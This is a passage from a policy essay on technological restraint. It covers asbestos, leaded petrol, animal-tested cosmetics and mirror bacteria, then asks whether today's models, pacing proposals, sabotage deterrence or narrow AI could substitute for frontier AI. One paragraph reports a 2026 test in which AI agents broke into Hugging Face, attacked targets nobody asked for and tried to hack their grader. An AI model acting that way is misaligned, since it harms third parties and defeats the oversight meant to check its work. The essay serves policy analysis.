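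The court's calculations weighed against banning the smaller uses. By the EPA's own estimates, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128–227 million, or about $43–76 million per life. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more Americans in those years than asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings combined. The EPA's totals were arguably too low, because it could count only the exposures it had measured, but the agency had chosen to defend its rule with them.

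The decision therefore did not rest on substitutes alone, and the EPA might have lost even with good data on them. A comparison with Europe suggests that the legal standard mattered more than the technology. European and American firms had much the same replacements available, but in 1999 the European Union adopted a ban on chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in wide use, to take full effect by 2005.

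American industry gave up most asbestos without a general ban. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, in large part because lawsuits by sick workers made asbestos expensive to sell. By then, only producers of chlorine and caustic soda still imported raw asbestos. They made these chemicals by passing electricity through salt water and used asbestos diaphragms to keep the products apart.

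In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, which some chlorine plants still used. Congress had amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, removing the requirement that the agency choose the "least burdensome" regulation but requiring it to consider whether feasible alternatives would be available in time. Chlorine manufacturers already had an alternative in polymer membranes, which they had used since the 1970s. The rule stopped the industry's asbestos imports almost immediately and gave its eight remaining asbestos-using plants at least five years to convert, with up to 12 years for a firm that had three. The EPA had first proposed two years, but it allowed more time to avoid a shortage of chlorine, which cities use to disinfect drinking water.

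Membranes had been on sale for decades before the 2024 ban, so their availability alone does not explain it. The law had also changed, and the industry had shrunk. Europe's ban had exempted existing chlorine plants. In June 2025 the EPA told the Fifth Circuit, where opponents had challenged the new rule, that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan within weeks.

### Leaded petrol

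In an engine, petrol can ignite too early and cause a knocking sound, which wastes power and can damage the cylinders. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented this. (He later led the work that introduced CFCs as refrigerants.)

He already knew that alcohol worked. Two months earlier, according to the historian William Kovarik, he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with alcohol. Refiners could also blend in benzene or change how they processed the oil. British drivers bought Cleveland Discol, a petrol blended with alcohol, from the late 1920s into the 1960s, and the American company Amoco sold a premium petrol without lead.

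Lead had the advantage that a gallon of petrol needed only about three grams, less than a thousandth of the fuel, while alcohol had to make up perhaps a fifth of it. At that rate an oil company would lose up to a fifth of its petrol sales to alcohol distillers. Alcohol also cost more than petrol in most places and could separate from it if water got into the tank. General Motors could patent its use of lead, whereas anyone could sell alcohol. Historians disagree about how much weight to give cost and patents, but both favoured lead.

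In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after an accident at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and its makers suspended sales in May 1925. The Surgeon General called a conference, where industry representatives argued that the country needed lead in its petrol and had no comparable alternative. A committee of experts examined garage workers and drivers for a few months. In January 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol if the government regulated its sale, but it warned that longer exposure might lead to different findings and asked for further studies. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the fuel's health effects.

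This case shows that having a substitute does not always lead to restraint. The alternatives in 1925 were at least as well proven as the refrigerants that diplomats relied on in 1987. But in 1925 the evidence of harm to the public was weak, because lead accumulates slowly and the committee had looked for quick effects. Patents also worked against restraint. DuPont could hope to make more money from CFC replacements than from CFCs, while the makers of leaded petrol held the patents on the dangerous product and could not patent alcohol.

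Restraint eventually began for a different reason. In 1975 American car makers started fitting catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. The EPA also cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol, most sharply in 1985, by which time the evidence that lead damages children's brains was much stronger. Japan had almost stopped using leaded petrol by then. The European Union banned it from 2000, with some delays, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP, which campaigned for the phase-out, estimates that it prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

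Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded petrol. Their engines need fuel with a very high octane rating, and regulators have to approve any replacement because an engine failure in the air can kill people. Countries phased out leaded petrol for cars without waiting for these aircraft to switch.

### Cosmetics tested on animals

Laboratories tested cosmetic ingredients on rabbits, mice and guinea pigs to find out whether they would irritate skin, cause allergies or damage organs over years of use. The tests harmed the animals, so nobody who stopped testing became safer by stopping.

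In 1993 European governments agreed that from 1998 they would ban the sale of cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals, if alternative tests were ready. The tests were not ready, and the European Commission postponed the ban to 2000, and then to 2002. This promise was very similar to Berger's and had the same result.

In 2003 the EU replaced the condition with fixed dates. It banned animal tests on finished cosmetics from September 2004 and on ingredients from March 2009, whether or not alternatives existed. The ban on selling cosmetics that relied on such tests took effect in 2009 for most tests and in March 2013 for those hardest to replace. The later date covered tests for damage from repeated doses (including cancer and skin allergy), for harm to reproduction, and for how the body absorbs and gets rid of a substance.

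A 2011 review by Sarah Adler and colleagues, organised by the Commission, found that the tests could not all be replaced by the ban's 2013 date. The experts estimated that full replacement of the tests for skin allergy would take until 2017–2019, and they could not estimate a date for the tests covering cancer, reproduction and damage from repeated doses. The Commission could have proposed a delay or exemptions for innovative ingredients, but it let the ban take effect on 11 March 2013. It explained that a delay would go against the political decision of 2003 and make companies and researchers less determined to find alternatives. It had spent about €238 million on alternative methods between 2007 and 2011.

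The ban helped produce new tests, although it was not the only cause. International guidelines now include several tests that use laboratory-grown human skin. In 2021 they added combinations of cell tests and computer predictions for skin allergy, two years later than the experts had forecast. Nobody has a complete replacement for the long-term tests.

Companies gave up some new ingredients, but they could keep using thousands of existing ones with safety data from before the ban, and ingredients that firms had tested for other products, such as medicines. Going without does not count as a substitute here, so restraint came before a substitute, at least for the function of proving a new ingredient safe, though shoppers could already buy products such as lipstick without the new ingredients.

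Two other things made the ban easier. Cosmetics testing in the EU had already fallen from about 9,000 animals in 2004 to 344 in 2009, so the 2013 decision affected few laboratories there. Because the rule covered sales, it also applied equally to French and American companies. A ban only on testing would have let foreign competitors keep an advantage.

The EU's ban on animal testing for cosmetics has a large gap, because EU law on industrial chemicals can still require animal tests to protect the workers who handle an ingredient. In November 2023 the EU's General Court upheld orders for such tests on two sunscreen ingredients used only in cosmetics.

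### Mirror bacteria

Life on Earth builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic cell made entirely of the reversed versions. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. Several of them had been working towards mirror cells.

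Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror infection. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria either. A mirror bacterium could feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and perhaps spread through soil and oceans, infecting people, animals and plants. The scientists supported these concerns with a technical report of about 300 pages, but the risk remains a prediction from known biology.

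People had wanted mirror bacteria mainly for manufacturing. The body's enzymes can't easily break down mirror-image molecules, so drugs made from them could last longer. Mirror bacteria might produce such molecules cheaply in bulk, and ordinary viruses could not ruin a batch.

The scientists' case for restraint relied partly on substitutes for these functions. Chemists can make short mirror-image molecules without using cells. Etelcalcetide, a drug for kidney patients that American regulators approved in 2017, consists mostly of mirror-image amino acids. For use in factories, researchers have rewritten the genetic code of ordinary bacteria so that none of the viruses tested could infect them. Short mirror-image molecules are affordable and virus-resistant bacteria are proven in the laboratory, but large mirror-image proteins are very laborious to make.

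The disagreement is over large proteins, which cells assemble with ribosomes. A mirror ribosome working in a test tube could replace mirror bacteria as a source of drugs, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to build, so making one would bring the dangerous bacteria closer. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose group has made mirror versions of several enzymes, argued in 2025 that work on mirror molecules should continue because a living mirror cell is still far off. Others want research to stop short of building a mirror ribosome.

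Scientists continued the discussion in 2025, including at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. This restraint required little sacrifice, because no company was selling the organism, most experts thought it at least a decade away, and an escaped mirror bacterium would threaten its makers as much as anyone else. Calling it restraint also stretches the term, since no one can yet make mirror cells.

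### The cases side by side

The table counts a substitute only if it was proven and affordable for the technology's main function when people made the decision.

| | Gave it up | Kept it, or went back to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Substitute** | CFC sprays (US, 1978); biological weapons (US, 1969); DDT on cotton (US, 1972); the most toxic pesticides (Sri Lanka, 1984–98); most long-lasting landmines (US, 1990s); chrysotile (US, 2024); mirror bacteria (since 2024) | Leaded petrol (1920s onwards); CFC sprays (Europe, until the late 1980s); methyl bromide on strawberries (US, after 2005); landmines (Finland, 2026) |
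| **None, or only a partial one** | Half of CFC use (1987 treaty); self-destructing landmines (some western European countries, 1997); cosmetics tested on animals (EU, 2013) | Mixed landmines (US, since 1998); chemical weapons (US, 1969); some asbestos products (US, 1991); synthetic fertilisers and pesticides (Sri Lanka, 2021) |

Leaded petrol, in the top right, is the clearest evidence that having a substitute is not enough to bring about restraint. The cosmetics ban, in the bottom left, comes closest to showing that restraint does not require a proven and affordable substitute. The 1987 treaty is weaker evidence for this, because diplomats knew of refrigerants that looked promising on paper and could meet part of the target by replacing spray cans.

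The table includes technologies that people kept, but it is not a representative sample, so it can't show how much substitutes help. Landmines appear in four boxes, but these entries are not independent evidence, because the European exits, the American promise and the 1997 signatures all concern one treaty. A case in the top left box does not establish that the substitute was the reason for restraint. Nixon, for example, had found germ weapons slow and unreliable as well as redundant.

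Several entries could be classified differently. Finland belongs in the bottom right if its replacements were too expensive to buy in the numbers a long war would need. American brake makers in 1991 had substitutes for only some vehicles. Anyone who defines the function of cosmetics testing as "selling cosmetics" would say the EU had a substitute all along.

Cases where there was neither a substitute nor restraint seem to be the best support for the claim that restraint needs a substitute, but the evidence for them comes mostly from people who wanted to keep the technology. The Pentagon said that it could not defend South Korea without landmines, and has never published the assumptions behind the war games it cited. According to Human Rights Watch, James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American forces there, called the mines' usefulness to those forces "minimal". If he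 was right, the American refusal to give up landmines belongs at least partly with leaded petrol, among the cases where restraint failed despite a substitute. Sri Lanka's ban on fertilisers and pesticides is better evidence, because the government went ahead with it and the rice harvest fell.

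## What would a substitute for frontier AI have to replace?

Companies and governments want more capable general models to do paid work in many occupations, speed up science and AI research, and give them an edge in cyber operations and war. The companies also need revenue from stronger models to justify their spending commitments. The engineers who replaced CFCs could list what a refrigerant had to do, but no such list for frontier AI can be complete, because people buy a general model partly for jobs they haven't thought of yet. The largest functions are still clear enough to consider one at a time.

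### Paid work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts first. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before.

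These payments show that businesses find the models useful, but not how many jobs the models can do from start to finish. In late 2025, researchers tested AI agents on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video-game development. The best agent could fully automate 2.5% of the projects, AI Safety Newsletter reported. Models have improved a good deal since then, so that figure is out of date.

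Today's models can keep doing the work they do now. The people who already do the remaining work are a proven substitute for a stronger model, which would add speed and a lower price.

### Science and AI research

The hoped-for gains in science are the largest and the hardest to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Human scientists using today's models might find the same cures later, but for a patient in his father's position, a delay of a few years would be fatal. However, Amodei's company sells the technology, and his forecast gives little indication of how much of the progress needs stronger general models.

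There is better evidence for AI research. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier, models could barely write a coherent line of code. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. METR's finding is more informative than the share of code Claude wrote, which doesn't show who chose the experiments.

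Human researchers could do this work at about half the speed. Whether that matters depends mostly on what competitors do. A company that gave up AI help while its rivals kept it would need a year for progress that took them six months. If every company gave it up, none would fall behind, but the results of the research would arrive later.

### Cyber and military advantage

Nobody publishes a price for this function, but governments already act as if it were very valuable. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026). Officials had found that GPT-5.6's capabilities were similar to those that prompted the restrictions on Anthropic.

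Militaries want AI for speed as much as for power. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

Defenders have partial substitutes for frontier AI. Late in 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Attackers have no substitute, at least for the advantage over an opponent, because an army that wants to decide faster than its enemy needs a system that is faster than the enemy's.

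### The revenue that justifies the investment

Revenue serves the company and its investors rather than the user, but it can still block restraint. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 2 November, is the source of the figures above. It also discloses about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

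Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. (The much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting effect of the company's rising value.) Sales therefore roughly cover the current cost of running the business, but not the expansion Anthropic has committed to, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

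DuPont could afford to lose CFCs, which brought in 2.2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacement. An AI company that stopped training stronger models would keep its existing products but lose the growth it was relying on to repay its debts. It could renegotiate its contracts, or governments could compensate it, as the Montreal Protocol's fund compensated developing countries. Each new financial commitment makes either option more expensive, so stopping earlier is financially easier.

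### Lost benefit or a rival's gain?

| Function | What could serve instead | What would still be missing | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid work | Today's models and human workers | Cheaper, faster work on harder tasks | Lost benefit to the public; rivalry gain between firms |
| Science | Human scientists with today's models | Earlier cures and discoveries | Lost benefit |
| AI research | Human researchers with less AI help | About half the speed | Rivalry gain |
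| Cyber and military advantage | Better defences; a rival's matching restraint | The lead over the rival | Rivalry gain |
| Revenue | Sales of existing models; compensation | Growth to meet spending commitments | Lost benefit to investors; rivalry gain between firms |

In the earlier two-country illustration, a rivalry gain of 5 would leave each country 1 better off by cheating, even if it had a perfect substitute worth the same 10 as the technology. Work on substitutes is therefore most useful in the first two rows of the table. In the next two, something has to reduce the rival's gain.

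The result also depends on the harm a country expects from its own AI. It suffers the harm from its rival's system whether or not it abstains, so only the harm from its own system gives it a reason to hold back. Suppose each country thinks its own AI would be harmless and the other's would cause 4 units of harm. The substitute must now be worth more than 15 for either to give up AI without a treaty. If the substitute is worth 7, a treaty would still leave both better off (7 each, against 6 in a race), but it would hold only if the penalty for breaking it were above 8.

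Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it, that the right choices can make the risk very small, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

People who expect much more harm from AI hardly need a substitute to give it up. If each country expected its own system to cause a harm of 16, it would abstain even without a substitute, as most biologists seem ready to do with mirror bacteria. Much of the disagreement about whether AI has a substitute is probably disagreement about risk.

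### Stopping at today's models

The simplest candidate is to keep using existing models and not train stronger ones. Today's models are already proven and on sale, while HFC-134a, the leading replacement for CFC refrigerants, was neither in 1987. A freeze would let customers keep everything they now pay for, and companies still learning how to use the models could keep finding new uses for years.

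People who relied on today's models instead of frontier AI would lose whatever only stronger models could do. Nobody knows how much that is. It includes most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which models couldn't complete in late 2025, and, if Amodei's forecast is right, many cures for diseases. Today's models can therefore replace frontier AI for what people already use it for, but only partly for what they hope it will do.

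A freeze would also leave some of the harm in place. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, running in a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's computers. Freezing AI at today's models would prevent that if the danger comes from greater capability, but it would still allow the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

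That line is hard to draw in practice. Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, while its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate that this delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A freeze that covered only large training runs would therefore do little to slow dangerous capabilities. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow more of the progress, but it would also stop some research that people want, including research on making models cheaper to run.

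Researchers could make some use of the time a freeze gave them. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world and studying their risks was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He says researchers can now learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If so, a freeze would give AI safety researchers the time and the reason to find something better, as the ozone treaty did for refrigerants.

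Researchers in 2029 may look back at the models of 2026 much as Amodei looks back at those of 2023. If the important failures appear only in stronger systems, studying today's models would eventually stop producing useful results, and nobody can say when.

### What the pacing proposals ask for

Neither of the best-known proposals of 2026 asks for a freeze. In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories say that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI development. Dean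 Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed but said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary.

The Decoder points out that the signatories don't agree with one another. The text was designed so that people who want a slowdown soon and people who only want the option could both sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, called the text "softpedaling". He objected in particular to the phrase about realising AI's potential, which he thought presented a mortal danger as a good thing that needs some extra care.

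The letter does not discuss substitutes. Its signatories are worried about the rivalry gain, and they want treaty mechanisms for checking what others are doing and responding to cheating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which no company can risk slowing down alone.

Amodei went further in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

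His second essay, on 30 November, set out principles for a law. The most concrete is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

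A four-week delay deprives society of so little that it needs no substitute, but it falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei says would help. By Lifland's numbers, even the longer waiting period would give less than half a year, although other parts of the proposed law might add more. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

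Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say which objection would remain if every country joined, and suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would still oppose a full pause. Amodei's answer would help anyone trying to replace frontier AI. If he would accept a pause that included China, his objection is that a rival would gain, which verification could prevent. If he would still refuse, he thinks the lost benefit is too great, and only a better substitute or a higher estimate of the risk would change his mind.

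Investors have not punished Anthropic for its small steps. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced them, though other news may have moved the price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators on its own but leave the other steps until the whole industry acts. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, work that its waiting period slows down.

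### Sabotage as a security guarantee

A different kind of substitute would replace the need to win the race. Nuclear weapons did something like this in 1969, when they left the United States with little reason to match a rival's biological weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a similar standoff is forming around AI. In their account, a state is in danger if its rival builds a vastly more powerful AI, whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control. The state will therefore disable the project before it succeeds, and because each side knows this, both will be discouraged from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

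*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating methods of sabotage, from covert ones such as cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. If the threat is strong enough to deter a rival, nobody has to carry it out. The paper notes that states have often sabotaged each other's military projects, and that mutual sabotage may arise without anyone choosing it as a policy.

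In the illustration, a country that cheats gets 11 and one that keeps to the agreement gets 7. Suppose a country whose project is sabotaged falls back on today's models, still worth 7, but loses what it spent. If that loss is 4, the threat of sabotage deters cheating only when sabotage would succeed more than half the time. If the loss is 12, a success rate above a quarter is enough. Expensive, concentrated projects are easier to deter than cheap ones, so the threat could have some effect on an industry that builds giant data centres.

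The threat has to stay believable, and several things could weaken it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. A satellite can find a data centre but can't detect a better training method, and METR's finding suggests that a company can pull ahead partly through research its own models speed up. Companies will also protect themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better monitoring may make covert sabotage infeasible, and that if projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

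A threat to launch missiles at a nuclear-armed country's data centres is hard to make credible, because that country could retaliate. American officials faced the same problem in 1969, when they considered relying on nuclear weapons to deter gas attacks.

Another problem is deciding what justifies an attack. An army either has used germ weapons or it hasn't, but a training run might be for a better coding assistant, a weapon, or both. The general-purpose models that interest armies are often the same ones that businesses use. A state could attack a commercial project out of nervousness, or wait too long out of confidence.

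Even a stable standoff would replace only one function of frontier AI, which is protecting a state against losing to a rival. It would not help people with their accounts or cure their illnesses. Today's models and some form of security guarantee therefore complement each other. The models could cover much of the lost benefit and the guarantee could reduce the rival's gain, but neither looks sufficient alone.

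Amodei relies on a gentler guarantee, a technological lead. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A country can slow down safely for as long as its lead lasts, but Lifland thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years he wants. Export controls also make the other half of the plan, a shared slowdown, harder to achieve, because a government subject to them has little reason to believe that the country imposing them wants to slow down too.

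### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The American government refused to slow down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". By Alberto's account, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that it was meant to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. Each government objected that its rival would gain. Trump has since said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he also said in November that "we have to watch it".

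The White House announced on 25 September that the U.S. and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and Berkowitz (2026) reported it the next day in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the talks are not specifically about machines that surpass humans. The two governments' official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, differ little except in that name. Both provide for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and for a channel through which the governments can tell each other about incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

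Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries should use the talks to share good practice for testing advanced models and to keep human judgement in control. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this.

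These steps mainly address shared harm. A channel for incidents could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack. A rule that humans stay in military decisions would slightly reduce the rivalry gain, since it limits how far an army can exploit a faster machine. But without a written text or any way to check compliance, neither side could rely on the rule much. The United States still restricts China's access to the best chips while licensing some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

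In the United States, the White House and several AI companies signed an accord that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to his first. Some members of Congress want far more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

### Nothing can replace it, or nobody needs it

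Many people in the industry think frontier AI has no substitute, partly because it is general. If people want a system that can take on any problem, including ones nobody has listed, replacing it function by function always leaves something out. Speeding up AI research is the hardest function to replace, because the goal is stronger AI, and no substitute short of that will do. Amodei rejects a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Of these, a substitute could provide only the benefits.

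The opposite view is that people want what AI does for them, and few need a superhuman general system to get it. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, which is slower but would still be extraordinary in almost any other business. An open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, organised by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, has more than 50,000 signatures. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a proponent of MAIM, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and buyers who share that worry have little reason to want one.

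But existing customers spent nine times as much within a year, while the models became much better. They may have been paying for the improvement, in which case they would lose a great deal in a freeze. Or they may have been rolling out tools that were already good enough, which takes large companies time. We can't tell which from revenue figures while new models keep arriving. Anthropic recently paused the general release of its new frontier models, and if the pause lasts, its sales over the following months will be some evidence of how much customers will pay for models that have stopped improving. The evidence will be imperfect because customers can still switch to a competitor that hasn't paused.

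## Could narrow AI be that substitute?

Narrow AI already does some scientific jobs better than any general model, and could replace frontier AI for those. It could do much less of the work that companies buy general models for, because that work mixes language, judgement and knowledge from many fields. Most proposals for doing without frontier AI keep some generality and remove something else, usually the ability to act without supervision.

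### What the proposals would allow

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many fields) and high intelligence (doing the work well). He would forbid systems that match or exceed the most capable people on all three, and would require careful management of systems that are strong on two. Systems that are strong on only one worry him least, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go superbly and does nothing else.

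So his tool AI does not have to be narrow. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he accepts general systems at human level and passive "oracles" that answer questions. He requires that people make the important decisions and that any autonomy come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way, but nobody can give such a guarantee for a large language model today. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs about how a system will behave, but researchers can so far produce them only for short programs and simple properties.

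To enforce this limit, he proposes measuring and capping the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Regulation would get stricter as systems became riskier. Developers of systems that score high on all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they were not careless, while developers of more limited systems would be protected from this liability.

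In May 2026 his institute published *A Better Path for AI*, a framework that, according to the Future of Life Institute, builds on the essay and on its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The launch text, reposted by Donline (2026), promises rules that give companies a market reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents, and tools that can compete commercially, as a substitute would have to. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* describe the tools as "purpose-built". That sounds closer to narrow AI than the 2025 essay did, but a tool built for one purpose, such as legal research, may still run on a general model.

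In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Chatbots learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like, whereas Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence about whoever wrote it. If a web page claimed that a pill cures cancer, the system would learn that somebody made the claim, and would weigh the claim against everything else it knew.

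Bengio's group suggests using Scientist AI to help human researchers and to supervise AI agents. The AI would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if the chance was too high. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described a different arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which AI is a collection of services that each do a bounded task with limited time and computing power. A translation service, for example, takes a document, returns a translation and stops. One service could develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted without a single system pursuing goals across all of them. Drexler offered this partly as a forecast, since companies already develop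 AI product by product.

| Proposal | What it could do | What it would lack | Is it narrow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised systems such as AlphaFold | One kind of task | Generality, and usually autonomy | Yes |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Anything short of high autonomy, generality and intelligence together | At least one of the three | Sometimes |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Answer questions in any field | Goals and the means to act | No |
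| Drexler's services | One bounded task each, any task together | A single agent in charge | Each service is, the collection is not |

A rule that permits one of these proposed substitutes can block another. A cap on computing power would not affect AlphaFold, but Scientist AI might need a training run as large as a frontier model's, so the cap could block both Scientist AI and the technology it was meant to replace.

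### Where specialised systems lead

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition on proteins whose shapes the organisers had not yet published, its typical error in placing the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best entry. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. A general model that needs an accurate protein structure would do best to run AlphaFold.

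AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. On a standard test it placed 76% of small molecules correctly. Vina, an established program, placed 52% correctly, even though it was given the protein's measured shape. In *Runs N' Poses*, a 2025 benchmark, AlphaFold 3 and similar systems did much worse on molecules that bind in ways unlike those in their training data, as new drugs often do.

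Specialised systems have done well in other sciences too. AlphaGenome, which DeepMind announced in June 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect nearby genes. In DeepMind's tests, it matched or beat the best existing models in 24 of 26 comparisons. DeepMind's weather model GenCast was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures, and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. The European centre that runs the older system began running its own AI model in February 2025.

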